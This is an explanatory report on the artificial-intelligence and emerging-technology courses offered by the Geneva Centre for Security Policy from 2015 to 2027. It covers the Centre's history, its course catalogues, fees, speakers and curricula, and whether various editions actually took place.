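# Courses on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy

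## The Centre and its first courses on AI, up to 2024

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is an international foundation in Geneva, backed by the Swiss government, that trains diplomats, military officers and other officials in security policy. Much of its work is executive education, meaning short or mid-career courses for working professionals that usually lead to a certificate rather than a degree. It has taught courses on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2015. These courses cover how AI may affect war, diplomacy and ethics, not how to build it. Almost all public information about them comes from the Centre's own catalogues, flyers and web pages. A catalogue entry is evidence that the Centre planned a course, but there is less evidence that the planned courses ran.

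### A Swiss foundation with 55 member states

The Centre traces its origin to the summit of 19 November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Versoix, just outside Geneva, to try to slow the nuclear arms race. According to GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Swiss government concluded that it needed more expertise in international security and designed a nine-month course for officials from Switzerland and abroad. That course predates the Centre, which now runs its successor.

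Adolf Ogi, the Swiss defence minister, launched the foundation in 1995 to give the course a permanent home and a wider reach, and eleven states agreed to name a representative to its board, the Foundation Council. In 1994 Swiss voters had refused to supply troops for United Nations peacekeeping, and GCSP (2023) describes the new body as a Swiss contribution to "international burden sharing". In 1996 Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with non-member states, and offered the Centre as part of its contribution.

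The council has since grown to 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva. Most members send their ambassador in Geneva. China joined in 2010, and the list in GCSP's *30th Anniversary Catalogue* (2025) also includes the United States, India, Pakistan, Ukraine and Belarus, but not Russia. However, Fred Tanner, the director from 2006 to 2013, recalls course participants from Russia, China "and even North Korea".

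Switzerland supports the foundation, and third parties provide about 25% of its annual funding. Part of that comes from voluntary contributions by council members, recently including Austria, Canada, China, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations, the European Union, the Saudi foreign ministry and several private foundations have also funded work there.

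### Kinds of course, and who pays for them

The Centre groups its courses by length and client. Its three advanced courses are the eight-month Leadership in International Security Course (LISC), the eight-week European Security Course (ESC) and the eight-week New Issues in Security Course (NISC). Open-enrolment courses are short, with published dates and fees, and any qualified person may apply. Each customised course is open only to a single client, such as a ministry or an international organisation, which may choose the topics, language, length and location.

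Participants or their employers pay the fees for open-enrolment courses. Clients commission customised courses, and GCSP says that partners often fund all or part of the projects they commission. The Swiss government pays directly for some teaching, such as a yearly seminar for generals and admirals. A scholarship fund, financed by donations, supports people who cannot afford the fees, with preference for applicants from the least developed countries.

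Customised courses make up over 60% of the Centre's 2026 portfolio, according to GCSP's *Executive Education*. The catalogues give dates and descriptions for the open courses but only examples of the customised ones, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. A ministry could have bought a week of teaching on military AI in any of these years without it appearing in any public record.

### The first AI course and Nayef Al-Rodhan

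In 2015 the Centre offered its first course on AI, "Artificial Intelligence: Security, Ethical, and Existential Implications". In 2016 it added "Transformative Technologies and Security", which covered AI alongside other fast-moving fields such as biotechnology and human enhancement. In 2018 it combined this course with one on the security of outer space and one on neurophilosophy, the use of brain science to address philosophical questions, to form the Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium.

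Nayef Al-Rodhan, a neuroscientist and philosopher, created the symposium, according to GCSP's *Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium 2027*. He came to the Centre through Gerard Stoudmann, its director from 2002 to 2006. Stoudmann had arrived a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wanted to expand the curriculum beyond traditional security policy, including into new technologies. He and Al-Rodhan shared many views, wrote a book together, and started what became the Geopolitics and Global Futures Department. Al-Rodhan is the department's director as of December 2026, according to GCSP's *Transformative Technologies*.

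His writing from the period suggests what the early teaching was like. *Ethical and Security Implications of Emerging Technologies* (Al-Rodhan, 2015), a lecture he gave in Cyprus that October, began with the speed of change. He cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and the Carlson curve, its counterpart for DNA sequencing. He said that technology in itself is neither good nor bad, but that nobody can ignore the potential for misuse. He then argued that technologies influence all aspects of security, not only the security of states, a claim that underlies much of his department's work.

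Al-Rodhan counts five such dimensions: human, national, transnational, environmental and transcultural. He calls the resulting view "multi-sum security", in contrast to the zero-sum picture in which one state's gain is another's loss. In his view, no state can stay secure for long if it neglects the other dimensions. An AI surveillance system, for example, might protect a government against foreign spies (national security) but take away its citizens' liberties (human security), so judging it by the first effect alone would be a mistake.

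The scheme's weakness is its breadth. Scholars have long objected that human security, a related concept, covers everything from epidemics to armies and so gives a minister no way to decide which to deal with first. The scheme's five dimensions are open to the same objection. This may matter less in a one-day course, where the list can serve as a reminder of who might be harmed.

Al-Rodhan's writing on AI includes *The Moral Code*, which starts from the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction: a robot must protect humans, obey instructions and preserve itself, in that order. In the stories people get hurt anyway, because a robot receives conflicting instructions or exploits an ambiguity in the laws. Al-Rodhan concludes that robotics now needs a much more nuanced moral code. Asimov wrote his plots to make the laws fail, so they are poor evidence about real machines,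 but the point that a short list of rules is not enough does not depend on them.

The title of another essay by Al-Rodhan, *The Security Implications and Existential Crossroads of Artificial Intelligence*, is very close to that of the 2015 course, which suggests that the course grew out of his work. The essay distinguishes technologies whose danger is obvious, such as nuclear arms, from those with more mixed potential, such as genetic engineering, where advocates on both sides have made convincing cases.

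The technology part of the symposium was also philosophical. GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2022* lists AI, autonomous weapons, big data and virtual reality as subjects for the 2022 edition, which would also address equality, ethics and "our very existence" alongside security. Participants were to learn to define the impact of these technologies, think critically about it, and identify future risks and debates. GCSP's *Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium* lists the further aim of analysing what the technologies mean for moral philosophy.

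### Jean-Marc Rickli and the character of war

Jean-Marc Rickli came to the same technologies through the study of war. He earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford and taught at King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi before joining the Centre. By 2024, according to a profile by the Geneva Graduate Institute, he was its Head of Global and Emerging Risks and represented it in the United Nations expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons. He also co-chaired a working group on emerging security challenges in the Partnership for Peace Consortium.

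Rickli founded and directs the Polymath Initiative, a privately funded programme at the Centre. Its purpose is to build a community of scientists who can work between research and policymaking.

His best-known idea is in *Surrogate Warfare*, a book he wrote with Andreas Krieg. They argue that states increasingly hand the burden of fighting to substitutes to spare their own soldiers, budgets and voters. The substitute may be a militia, a private company, or a machine such as an armed drone or a cyber weapon. AI matters to the argument because a machine that needs less supervision can take over more of the burden. One can object that the word "surrogate" covers too much, because a government choosing between a militia and a drone would care that only the militia has its own aims and may turn on its patron.

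Rickli's team, which the Centre calls a cluster, has built its courses around a distinction between threats and risks. GCSP (2020) says that a state faces a threat when another actor has both the capability and the intention to harm it. If either is missing, the state faces only a risk. A risk is the probability of a future event multiplied by its utility (here, how bad it would be). People can identify a threat precisely, but risks depend more on judgement, so there are more of them. GCSP (2020) argues that states faced threats in the Cold War and now face risks. New technologies add to the number of risks because they spread quickly and give small groups and even individuals a strategic reach that once belonged to states. A government cannot prepare a defence against every risk, so it should put its effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover.

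The second half of this is more convincing than the first. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the cluster kept the text and added the war, alongside COVID-19, as a perfect illustration of the new landscape of risks. Yet an invading army is a threat by the cluster's own definition, because it has both capability and intention. States faced both threats and risks after 2022, and the case for resilience does not depend on the claim that threats belong to the past.

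Rickli taught this material in the early course "Disruptive Technologies and Geopolitics". Its flyer, GCSP's *Disruptive Technologies and Geopolitics*, is undated but probably no later than 2019, since GCSP (2019) offered the course as two days on demand and the flyer gives over 6,500 alumni, against more than 8,200 in the catalogue for 2020. The course's premise is that people call almost every technical advance a breakthrough, but only some advances affect geopolitics. AI was the chief example, since methods that had succeeded at games were moving into business and the armed forces.

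The two days ran through six topics:

- the history of technology's impact on international security and geopolitics
- the nature of present-day security and warfare
- emerging technologies and their disruptive power
- how to identify a disruptive technology
- a critical view of technology's impact
- the geopolitics of disruptive technologies

The fourth topic is the practical one, a method for telling an important technology from a fashionable one, though the flyer does not explain it. The Centre aimed the course at officials, journalists, engineers, risk managers and people in the defence industry, and taught it through expert talks, case studies and discussions led by participants. One past participant found some of the prospects "quite frightening".

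### What changed between 2019 and 2024

Rickli's cluster renamed its technology course every year and then stopped listing one, while Al-Rodhan's department kept the same course title throughout. The table covers both, along with a course from a separate cluster on strategic foresight, which means working out several possible futures in a structured way.

| Catalogue | Rickli's cluster | Al-Rodhan's department | "Emerging Issues in International Security" |
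|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Disruptive Technologies and Geopolitics", 2 days, on demand | Transformative technologies, one of three themes | Open enrolment |
| 2020 | "Emerging Technologies and the Future of International Security", 2 days | "Transformative Technologies and Security", 1 day in Geneva | Open enrolment, 1 to 3 days |
| 2021 | "Technology and Geopolitical Disruption", 2 days; "Looking at the Edge", online | Same course, 1 day in Geneva | On request |
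| 2022 | "Looking at the Edge", online | Same course | On request |
| 2023 | "Looking at the Edge", online | Same course, 1 day in Geneva | On request |
| 2024 | "Looking at the Edge", 4 half-days online | Same course, 2 days online | On request |

The October 2021 version has the fullest description. In GCSP's *Catalogue 2021* (2021), the cluster argued that emerging technologies spread so fast that anyone can soon use them, for good or ill. Private individuals had used them to make up for shortages of masks and ventilators during the pandemic, and a few years earlier Islamic State had used digital technology to multiply its force. The course was meant to provide a framework for judging how AI, air and space technology, and neuroscience change the use of violence. The next calendar (GCSP, 2022) did not list the course.

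"Looking at the Edge: Understanding the Frontiers of Geopolitical Risk" replaced it, with a slightly different subject. The new course covered "frontier risks", which arise as technology takes people further into areas such as outer space, digital networks and the natural world. It began with older geopolitical risks, moved to new ones, and ended with how companies and public bodies can prepare. The first course description listed AI as one of the frontiers, while the next used the phrase "digital and cognitive spaces" instead. Comments from participants in 2021 and 2022 confirm that the course ran in at least those two years.

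GCSP moved its course *Emerging Issues in International Security* from the open calendar to the list of courses offered only on request. The course opens with the question of whether artificial intelligence and terrorism are linked. It pairs the technologies of AI and distributed ledgers (the shared records that underlie cryptocurrencies) with the global problems of health security and terrorism, and it teaches the basics of strategic foresight. The Centre designed it for people who work on international security in government and elsewhere, and for risk analysts in companies, and set the fee at 1,000 Swiss francs.

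The symposium's format changed more than its content. Until 2023 it ran for three consecutive days in Geneva, one for each subject. For 2024 the Centre moved it online, doubled it to six days and spread them over February, June and October, with the technology part held separately in October. The Centre also continued to run a course on cyber security through these years, from 2023 under the longer title "Cyber Security in the Context of International Security".

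From 2020 to 2024, no course in the open calendar had artificial intelligence in its title, although the first one, in 2015, had. AI had become one item under "transformative", "emerging" or "disruptive" technologies. The department's list of such technologies, which runs from machine learning and "moral robots" to hypersonic missiles, stayed the same in all five catalogues. Lecturers may well have updated their material even though the list did not change. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 prompted Rickli's cluster to add a sentence to "Looking at the Edge" in GCSP's *2024 Catalogue* (2024) on how large language models were altering people's relationship with information and knowledge.

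## Short courses on AI and frontier technologies, 2025 to 2027

Four short courses in GCSP's open calendar for 2025 to 2027 cover AI or might be expected to. None has AI in its title. Al-Rodhan's department teaches "Transformative Technologies and Security". Rickli's cluster teaches two courses on what it calls frontier technologies and frontier risks, according to GCSP's 2025 catalogue. A separate cyber security cluster teaches the fourth. The table gives the latest details GCSP has published for each.

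| Course | Latest dates announced | Format | Standard fee in Swiss francs | Place of AI in the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Transformative Technologies and Security" | October 2026; 2027 dates not yet confirmed | Online, two days in 2025 | 500 | First of several technologies |
| "The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies" | 12 to 21 May 2026 | Not stated | 1,275 (2025) | One of seven technologies |
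| "Looking at the Edge" | 3 to 12 November 2026 | Not stated for 2026; online in 2023 | 750 (2023) | One of four risks |
| "Cyber Security in the Context of International Security" | 14 to 21 September 2026 | Online, five days and a closing session | 3,200 | None |

The Centre's general course model, FlexLearn, combines self-paced online material, live sessions and follow-up in the participant's job. Participants receive a certificate if they complete all the modules to the course director's satisfaction.

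None of the four courses is described as offering practice with AI tools. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Essentials*, by contrast, is a practical programme for diplomats and civil servants. Its three two-day modules are taught in person between February and April 2026 and cost 2,400 francs in total, or 880 francs for a single module. Participants learn to design a GPT-based assistant for complex negotiations and use it in simulated ones.

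### "Transformative Technologies and Security" in October 2025

The October 2025 edition is the best documented of these courses. According to GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2025*, it took place online over a Thursday and a Friday, with 7.5 hours of live sessions. Thursday had two two-hour sessions, starting at 11:00 and 14:30 Geneva time. The first began at 6 a.m. in New York and 7 p.m. in Tokyo. On Friday, participants studied independently in the morning and then had three and a half hours of live sessions from 13:00. The Centre offered recordings for a limited time afterwards.

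The standard fee was 500 francs. GCSP alumni paid 400, and anyone who applied before September paid 425. GCSP recommended the course to officials of governments and international organisations, companies, non-governmental organisations, journalists, and people in defence planning or intelligence.

The Centre announced six speakers:

- Nayef Al-Rodhan of GCSP, a neuroscientist and philosopher
- Pierre-Alexandre Balland, chief data scientist at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, and a visiting professor at Harvard
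- Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich, who studies military technology
- Lennart Maschmeyer of Carleton University in Canada, who works on cyber security
- Neil Renic of the University of New South Wales in Canberra, a lecturer in ethics
- Markus Schmidt, founder of Biofaction, a company in Vienna that works on biotechnology and its place in society

This group suits a course with a declared focus on ethics and the future of warfare, but none of the six was listed as a machine-learning researcher, a tester of AI models, a regulator or an employee of a company that develops AI. A developer's employee could have told participants the most about what current systems do, but would also have had a stake in how officials see the industry. An independent tester would have known much of the same without having that stake, so the absence of a tester seems more serious.

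The timetable did not assign hours to speakers or subjects. If the time was divided equally, each speaker had 75 minutes, including questions. AI shared the programme with autonomous weapons, big data and virtual reality, so a participant may have heard only two or three hours on AI itself. That is enough time for an introduction to the main disputes, but hardly enough to also learn how the systems work.

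### Which AI risks the three editions name

The 2025 edition covered the same four subjects as the 2022 edition. According to its description, the course would include an analysis of "ethical dilemmas and security concerns", but the only one specified was autonomous weapons.

The Centre rewrote the course description for 2026, dropping big data and virtual reality, widening "autonomous weapons" to "autonomous systems", and adding human enhancement. GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2026* lists five "ethical fault lines": autonomy, responsibility, bias, surveillance and enhancement. It also mentions inequality and governance, and one of the course's aims is to learn to assess "unintended consequences". The description gives no speakers or timetable.

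GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2027* keeps the five fault lines. It adds biotechnology to the subjects and "governance gaps" to the problems. These gaps are areas where rules are missing or lag behind the technology. The fee is still 500 francs.

Three of the five fault lines are familiar from public debate about AI. Responsibility concerns who must answer for harm, such as when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Bias concerns systems that treat some groups worse than others, and surveillance concerns states or companies watching citizens. Enhancement mainly concerns changes to human bodies and minds, so it is only partly an AI risk. Autonomy could mean either a machine's freedom to act without human approval or a person's freedom to decide for themselves.

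None of the six course descriptions mentions loss of control, the risk that the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop or correct it when it acts against their wishes. The closest phrases are "unintended consequences" and "autonomy", if the latter refers to machines. Yet the department's first AI course, in 2015, had "existential implications" in its title.

The courses may cover more than their public descriptions show. A session on autonomous weapons could hardly avoid the question of human control, and a participant could raise the wider problem of loss of control in discussion. The Centre's experts also discuss more extreme dangers elsewhere. GCSP's 2025 annual report links to an article in the French magazine *L'Express* in which Rickli describes a nightmare scenario of an AI getting hold of a new pathogen. The descriptions show only that the Centre does not advertise loss of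 control as a subject of these courses, so they give an official who wants to study it no reason to choose one.

### The symposium in 2027

Participants can take "Transformative Technologies and Security" alone or as one of the three modules of the Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium. In November 2026 GCSP listed the next symposium for 1 April to 31 December 2027. The modules fall within that period, and teaching is not continuous.

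The closest full description is of the previous edition, which was an online programme for senior officials, security professionals, company leaders, journalists and academics, according to GCSP's *Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium 2026*. Participants would use case studies to explore subjects from space warfare to AI, and would learn to build future scenarios. The programme cost 1,200 francs, or 960 for alumni. If the other two modules cost the same as the technology one, a participant who booked all three together would save 300 francs.

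The 2027 calendar is not yet complete. The outer space module has dates in April, but the technology module has none. The Centre has announced a neurophilosophy course for January 2027, before the symposium opens. The Centre may hold another later in the year, since the January course has the month in its title.

### Two courses on frontier technologies and risks

"The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies" starts from the idea that technologies matter most in combination. GCSP's *The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies 2025* lists seven of them: AI, synthetic biology, neurotechnology, robotics, autonomous mobility, renewable energy and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains). A government that reviews each field separately could miss a danger that two of them create together. For example, an AI model that designs proteins poses a different security problem once many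 laboratories can make the proteins cheaply.

Seven technologies form 21 possible pairs and 35 groups of three, far more than a short course can examine, and the course description does not name any combination. The value of the course depends heavily on which combinations the teachers choose and whether they show that combining the technologies adds to the risks of the separate technologies. Synthetic biology with AI is an obvious candidate, while the security case for studying renewable energy with Web3 is harder to see.

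The Centre designed the course for executives and policymakers. It uses case studies, strategic planning exercises and discussion, and participants are meant to think through the effects on their own organisations. The subjects include economic, legal, environmental and health effects as well as security, which the course divides into informational, economic, physical and psychological types. The course also gives much more attention to benefits than Al-Rodhan's does, and participants are meant to develop strategies for using the technologies as well as for managing the dangers.

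The standard fee in 2025 was 1,275 francs, more than twice the fee for Al-Rodhan's course. The alumni fee was 1,020 francs. The Centre has not published the names of the speakers or the number of teaching hours, so it is hard to tell what the higher fee covers.

The cluster's other course, "Looking at the Edge", covers AI as one of four frontier risks, along with space, environmental resource management and cyber security. According to GCSP's *Looking at the Edge*, the 2026 edition begins with these risks and then covers how an institution can withstand a crisis and communicate during one. Participants practise foresight, systems thinking (looking for the causes that connect separate events) and strategic analysis. The course is for people who work in risk management, foresight or strategy in any sector. Applications closed on 13 October 2026.

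The Centre justifies attending by pointing to the COVID-19 pandemic, for which most organisations were unprepared. It argues that many more risks of similar likelihood and impact will emerge where technology, geopolitics and economics meet. The pandemic illustrates the harm of ignoring a known danger, but it is little help in deciding which of the four risks an organisation should prepare for first. The risks also require different preparations. A company can keep spare supplies in case trade is interrupted, but those would not help if an AI system it relied on gave bad advice.

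The description of the 2026 edition of GCSP's *Looking at the Edge* is almost identical to that of the 2024 edition. AI changed a great deal in those two years, so either the teachers updated the content without changing the description or the course became dated. The Centre has published no fee or speakers for 2026. The last known fee is 750 francs, for the 2023 virtual edition.

### The cyber security course

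The cyber course has the highest published fee of the four. GCSP's *Cyber Security in the context of International Security* (2026), a provisional programme dated 17 April, schedules five days on Zoom from 14 to 18 September and a closing session the following Monday. Gazmend Huskaj, who heads the Centre's cyber programme, directs the course and opens each day. Most days then combine hour-long expert sessions with group work.

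The expert sessions cover:

- strategic information and cyber operations, with Gérald Vernez, formerly the Swiss armed forces chief's delegate for cyber defence
- encryption, with a speaker still to be confirmed
- threats and operations in cyberspace, with Oleksii Baranovskyi of the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden
- international law, with Marika Ericson of the Swedish Defence University
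- security inside organisations, with Fredrik Blix of Stockholm University
- hybrid threats, which mix military and non-military means, with Josef Schroefl of the Hybrid Centre of Excellence in Helsinki
- diplomacy and governance, with Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar of the Digital Society Institute in Berlin
- national cyber risk, with Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cyber security for presidents Bush and Obama
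- cyber security in international security, with the security technologist Bruce Schneier

No session title in the programme mentions AI, although the cluster wrote in the 2025 catalogue that it planned to integrate AI into all its activities, including its courses. The speakers may well discuss AI in the sessions on threats, hybrid attacks and law, where it would fit naturally.

On the Friday, participants do a three-hour cyber crisis management exercise. Niko Orell, a retired lieutenant colonel who heads crisis management at GCSP, runs it with his colleague Clémentine Gaspar. The exercise has no lunch break, and participants are asked to eat while they work. The Centre has not published the scenario.

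Participants also write a policy brief on a problem from their own organisation, with help from the teachers during the week. The brief is the easiest way to bring AI into the course. For example, an official whose ministry was buying an AI system could write about how to protect it from attack.

GCSP's *Cyber Security in the Context of International Security 2026* describes a course for people who are, or soon will be, responsible for cyber security, including diplomats, officers, intelligence analysts and company staff. They need no technical background. By the end they should be able to trace a ransomware attack from the first break-in to the damage, decide which defences to prioritise, and explain their findings to decision-makers. They also receive a copy of Huskaj's book on offensive cyber operations.

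The standard fee is 3,200 francs. Governments and law enforcement agencies pay 2,500, and academics and non-governmental organisations pay 1,900. Alumni get 20% off the standard fee only, which brings it to 2,560 francs. An alumnus who works for a government therefore gains nothing from the discount, because the government rate is already lower.

### Which editions took place

The 2025 annual report confirms that Al-Rodhan's course ran on 30 and 31 October 2025, under the slightly different title "Transformative Technologies and the Future of Global Security". It does not name the other three courses. The chapter on Rickli's cluster covers its presentations, interviews and fellowships, and the cyber chapter refers only to briefings and "cyber-related training". Several other clusters named their open courses and gave participant numbers, so the omission is a reason to doubt that all three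 ran in 2025, but a weak one, because each cluster had only about a page and chose its own highlights.

Public sources do not confirm that any of the 2026 editions took place. The annual report appeared in April 2026, before the first was due. GCSP's *Courses and Events*, a listing from December 2025, gives planned dates for all four. The entry for "Transformative Technologies and Security" runs from 1 to 30 October 2026, which looks like a placeholder because the course lasted two days the year before.

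### Customised courses on AI

The annual report's section on customised courses for 2025 describes three projects, which cover leadership during disease outbreaks, leadership for women in humanitarian work, and migration management in the Western Balkans. Other chapters mention more, including courses for the German armed forces and for diplomats from the Gulf. None of the customised courses named in the report is mainly about AI.

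This is weak evidence that none existed. The Centre counted 85 executive seminars and workshops in 2025. If about 60% were customised, there were around 50, and the report names far fewer. Some clients in defence or intelligence may also prefer not to be named.

AI appears in the report as a teaching tool. The crisis management cluster delivered more than 20 courses and workshops in 2025, for clients including the European Commission and the United Nations Office at Geneva, and used "AI-enabled simulations" in its training. The report does not explain whether the AI wrote the scenarios, simulated the press, adjusted events to the participants' decisions or did something else. Participants may learn something about AI from these simulations, but the courses are about crisis management.

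Several events dealt more directly with AI, but they brought specialists together to exchange ideas rather than teaching participants what they did not know, as a course would. The arms control cluster held a roundtable with Professor Mary Cummings on what people can learn from self-driving cars about AI in weapons. Rickli's cluster organised a workshop on lethal autonomous weapons for a science and diplomacy week. The Centre, the Swiss foreign ministry and a United Nations counter-terrorism body also held an expert workshop on how using AI against terrorism affects human rights and the rule of law.

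Two parts of GCSP are more likely to offer customised teaching on AI. GCSP's *Global and Emerging Risks* offers public and private clients tailored training from Rickli's cluster, whose subjects include the effect of emerging technologies on security. The cyber programme reports that its briefings and training in 2025 supported leaders' decisions on business continuity, supply chains and "AI governance". It does not identify the clients or say how much time went to AI.

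## Technology teaching in the long courses for diplomats and officers

The Centre also teaches technology in its three advanced courses, LISC, NISC and ESC, and in a master's degree (MAS) that it runs alongside LISC. These programmes cover international security as a whole, so technology is one subject among many. The table compares a recent edition of each.

| Programme | Edition | Format | Tuition in Swiss francs | Technology in the outline |
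|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISC | 6 October 2025 to 28 May 2026 | In person | Free | One of 11 units |
| MAS | October 2026 to May 2027 | Full-time in Geneva | 17,900 | Part of one of five modules |
| NISC | 3 May to 25 June 2027 | Four weeks online, four in Geneva | Free | One of eight units |
| ESC | 26 January to 20 March 2026 | Four weeks online, four in Geneva | Free | No unit of its own |

None of the unit or module titles mentions AI.

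### The technology unit in LISC

LISC grew out of a course that the Swiss government designed after the 1985 summit, so it began its 40th edition in October 2025 even though GCSP was founded in 1995. In its 2025 catalogue, GCSP divided that edition into three blocks. Technology is in the second, "21st Century Security Challenges", which has a unit called "The International Security Implications of New Technologies" and three others on emerging challenges, conflict and peacebuilding, and leadership during a crisis. The first block covers the foundations of international security, decision-making, and how states share power and govern the international system. The third covers the world's regions and ends with a unit on alternative futures.

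Only the technology unit's title is public, so its hours, speakers, content and share of AI teaching are unknown. The edition lasted about 33 weeks. If all eleven units were the same length, the technology unit would take up about three weeks, ignoring holidays. GCSP counted more than 130 experts for the edition, or about 12 per unit if divided evenly. Even a one-week unit would probably allow more time than the two-day short course "Transformative Technologies and Security".

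AI could also come up elsewhere in LISC. It would fit under "Emerging Security Challenges", and the Centre's crisis management team may use AI-enabled simulations in "Leadership in Crisis", as it does in other courses.

### LISC from 2023 to 2027

The stated aims of LISC hardly changed between the 2023-2024 and 2026-2027 editions. Participants are meant to improve their leadership, gain tools for analysing security policy, learn to produce better policy responses and meet other professionals. None of these aims refers to technology.

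GCSP's *Leadership in International Security Course (LISC) 2023-2024* promised more than 200 outside experts, while GCSP's *Leadership in International Security Course (LISC) 2024-2025* promised more than 120. The figure stayed at about that level for the next two editions. The Centre may have invited fewer speakers or started counting them differently.

The entry rules stayed the same for three editions. According to GCSP's *Leadership in International Security Course (LISC) 2025-2026*, the course was open to mid-career professionals in national ministries, and the Centre considered applicants from international organisations, civil society, universities and companies case by case. All candidates needed some experience of peace and security issues. Serving officers also needed to have completed an advanced military staff course, which prepares officers for senior planning and command posts.

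The rule for candidates from outside government changed with the 41st edition, which GCSP scheduled for 5 October 2026 to 27 May 2027. GCSP's *Leadership in International Security Course (LISC) 2026-2027* advises them to consider the MAS instead. The MAS costs 17,900 francs, whereas LISC charges no tuition because Switzerland offers it as part of its contribution to the Partnership for Peace. LISC participants or their employers presumably still have to pay for eight months of living in Geneva.

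### Foresight exercises in all three courses

GCSP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the clearest account of a practical exercise that may have involved AI. In 2024, participants in LISC, ESC and NISC used strategic foresight to work on three complex problems: the Arctic, the governance of existential risks, and the forces affecting different regions as the world order shifts. They combined several foresight methods in a simulated setting, aiming to think further ahead than security policy usually does.

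Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Lists of them usually include AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. GCSP does not say which risks the participants discussed or which of the three courses used this exercise. Loss of control over AI would be a natural topic for an exercise on governing such risks. The descriptions of the Centre's short courses do not mention it.

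Foresight methods are well suited to teaching about AI because they remain useful after the facts have gone out of date. However, participants who do not know what current systems can do are likely to write vague scenarios, or to place a danger twenty years away when it already exists. LISC seems well ordered for this, since its unit on alternative futures comes at the end, after the one on new technologies.

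The Centre's staff could also draw on recent work on AI. In September 2024 a GCSP delegation attended a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI, where the Polymath Initiative organised a panel on how AI combines with other technologies. The main dangers the panel discussed were that AI-driven biotechnology could make it easier for malicious actors to turn pathogens into weapons, and that AI combined with neuroscience could allow new kinds of surveillance and manipulation. The panellists thought existing arms control could not deal with these risks, and recommended ways to review treaties, dedicated forums for discussion and joint research centres.

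The Centre also argued in the United Nations expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons that international humanitarian law makes human control of such weapons absolutely necessary. All this would suit a unit on new technologies, but there is no public evidence that the long courses used it.

### The master's degree

The MAS is a full-time degree that the University of Geneva awards in partnership with GCSP. It is worth 60 European (ECTS) credits, equal to a full year of study. Its directors are Catherine Hoeffler of the university's Global Studies Institute and Ivan Ureta of GCSP.

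The University of Geneva divides the 2026-2027 programme into five modules. One of them, "21st Century Security Challenges", covers conflict management, "the impact of new technologies", terrorism, cyber risks, health crises and climate change. The curriculum does not mention AI.

This module has the same title as the block of LISC that contains the technology unit. GCSP describes LISC as a dual-track programme that forms part of the MAS, so LISC and MAS participants probably share many classes. If so, the module is good evidence that LISC still covers new technologies in 2026-2027.

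The degree also includes advanced lectures on concepts in international security and a research paper of 10,000 to 12,000 words, written with faculty guidance. The paper must combine academic analysis with policy relevance. It offers a better opportunity to study AI in depth than anything else in the published outlines of the long programmes. A student could, for example, examine how a defence ministry should test an AI system before using it to select targets. The university does not publish a list of past papers with the curriculum, so it is unclear how many students have chosen such a subject.

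Applicants need a university degree or equivalent, several years of professional experience and good English. They submit two letters of recommendation and a 1,500-word writing sample. For the 2026 intake, the sample had to be about reform of the United Nations Security Council or the crisis of the "liberal world order". The university asks applicants how they will pay the fees and their living costs, and gives no refunds once the course has begun.

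The MAS looks like an expensive choice for an official mainly interested in AI. It makes more sense for someone who needs a degree in international security and wants to specialise in AI through the research paper.

### NISC and emerging technologies

NISC's purpose is to cover emerging problems, so it might be expected to teach more about AI than the other long courses. GCSP's *Marking 20 years of addressing new issues in security* (2019) traces it to a 1999 decision to add a third long course. Roland Dannreuther, a member of the faculty, became its first director, and the Centre's council members from Central and Eastern Europe were among its main supporters. Until then, security policy had mostly been about states and their armed forces. The new course, which began in 2000, also covered how the environment, technology and social inequality contribute to conflict.

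By 2019 emerging technologies had become more prominent in the curriculum. That June the 20th edition ended with a workshop for participants, former directors, staff and alumni. One of its four discussion groups, titled "Artificial Intelligence: A Challenge or Opportunity?", is the clearest example of an AI session in the public record of the long courses. The other three discussed small-arms trafficking, climate change and migration, and women's role in terrorism. The general conclusions from the four groups were that technology can reduce or amplify risks and that regulation matters.

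Participants then imagined the NISC curriculum of 2039, starting from questions such as how technology would have transformed the world by then. GCSP had also surveyed the course's alumni. The 64 who replied named disinformation, global health and the environment among the emerging issues that affected their jobs. AI does not appear in GCSP's summary of the results. Almost half said the main difficulty in dealing with emerging issues was how closely they are connected, and 20% said it was the speed of change.

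The editions since 2025 have kept the technology unit. The table lists the units in GCSP's order, based on the 2025 catalogue and GCSP's *New Issues in Security Course (NISC) 2026* and *New Issues in Security Course (NISC) 2027*.

| Place | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Changing Face of Security | Same | Same |
| 2 | The Environment, Health and the Movement of People | Same subjects, under "Human Security" | Same as 2026 |
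| 3 | **The Security Implications of Emerging Technologies** | **Security Implications of Emerging Technologies** | Terrorism and Organised Crime |
| 4 | Terrorism and Organised Crime | Same | **Security Implications of Emerging Technologies** |
| 5 | Law, the Economy and Security | Law, Economy, and Security | Advancing Peace in Times of Rupture |
| 6 | Conflict Management and Sustainable Peace | Building Peace in Turbulent Times | Law, Economy, and Security |
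| 7 | Regional Governance | Same | Same |
| 8 | Connecting the Dots of the New Issues in Security | New Issues in Security: Connecting the Dots | Same as 2026 |

The Centre kept the unit for 2027 but moved it from third to fourth in the sequence. In both 2026 and 2027 it belongs to the first module, which has four units taught online over four weeks. If the units are equally long, technology gets one week. The 25th edition, in 2025, had 63 experts for eight units, an average of about eight per unit.

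The unit on conflict has had a new title every year, while the technology unit has kept the same one. "Emerging technologies" is broad enough to cover whatever is new, so the unit's content may change from year to year. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the title whether the unit will deal mainly with AI or with something else, such as biotechnology.

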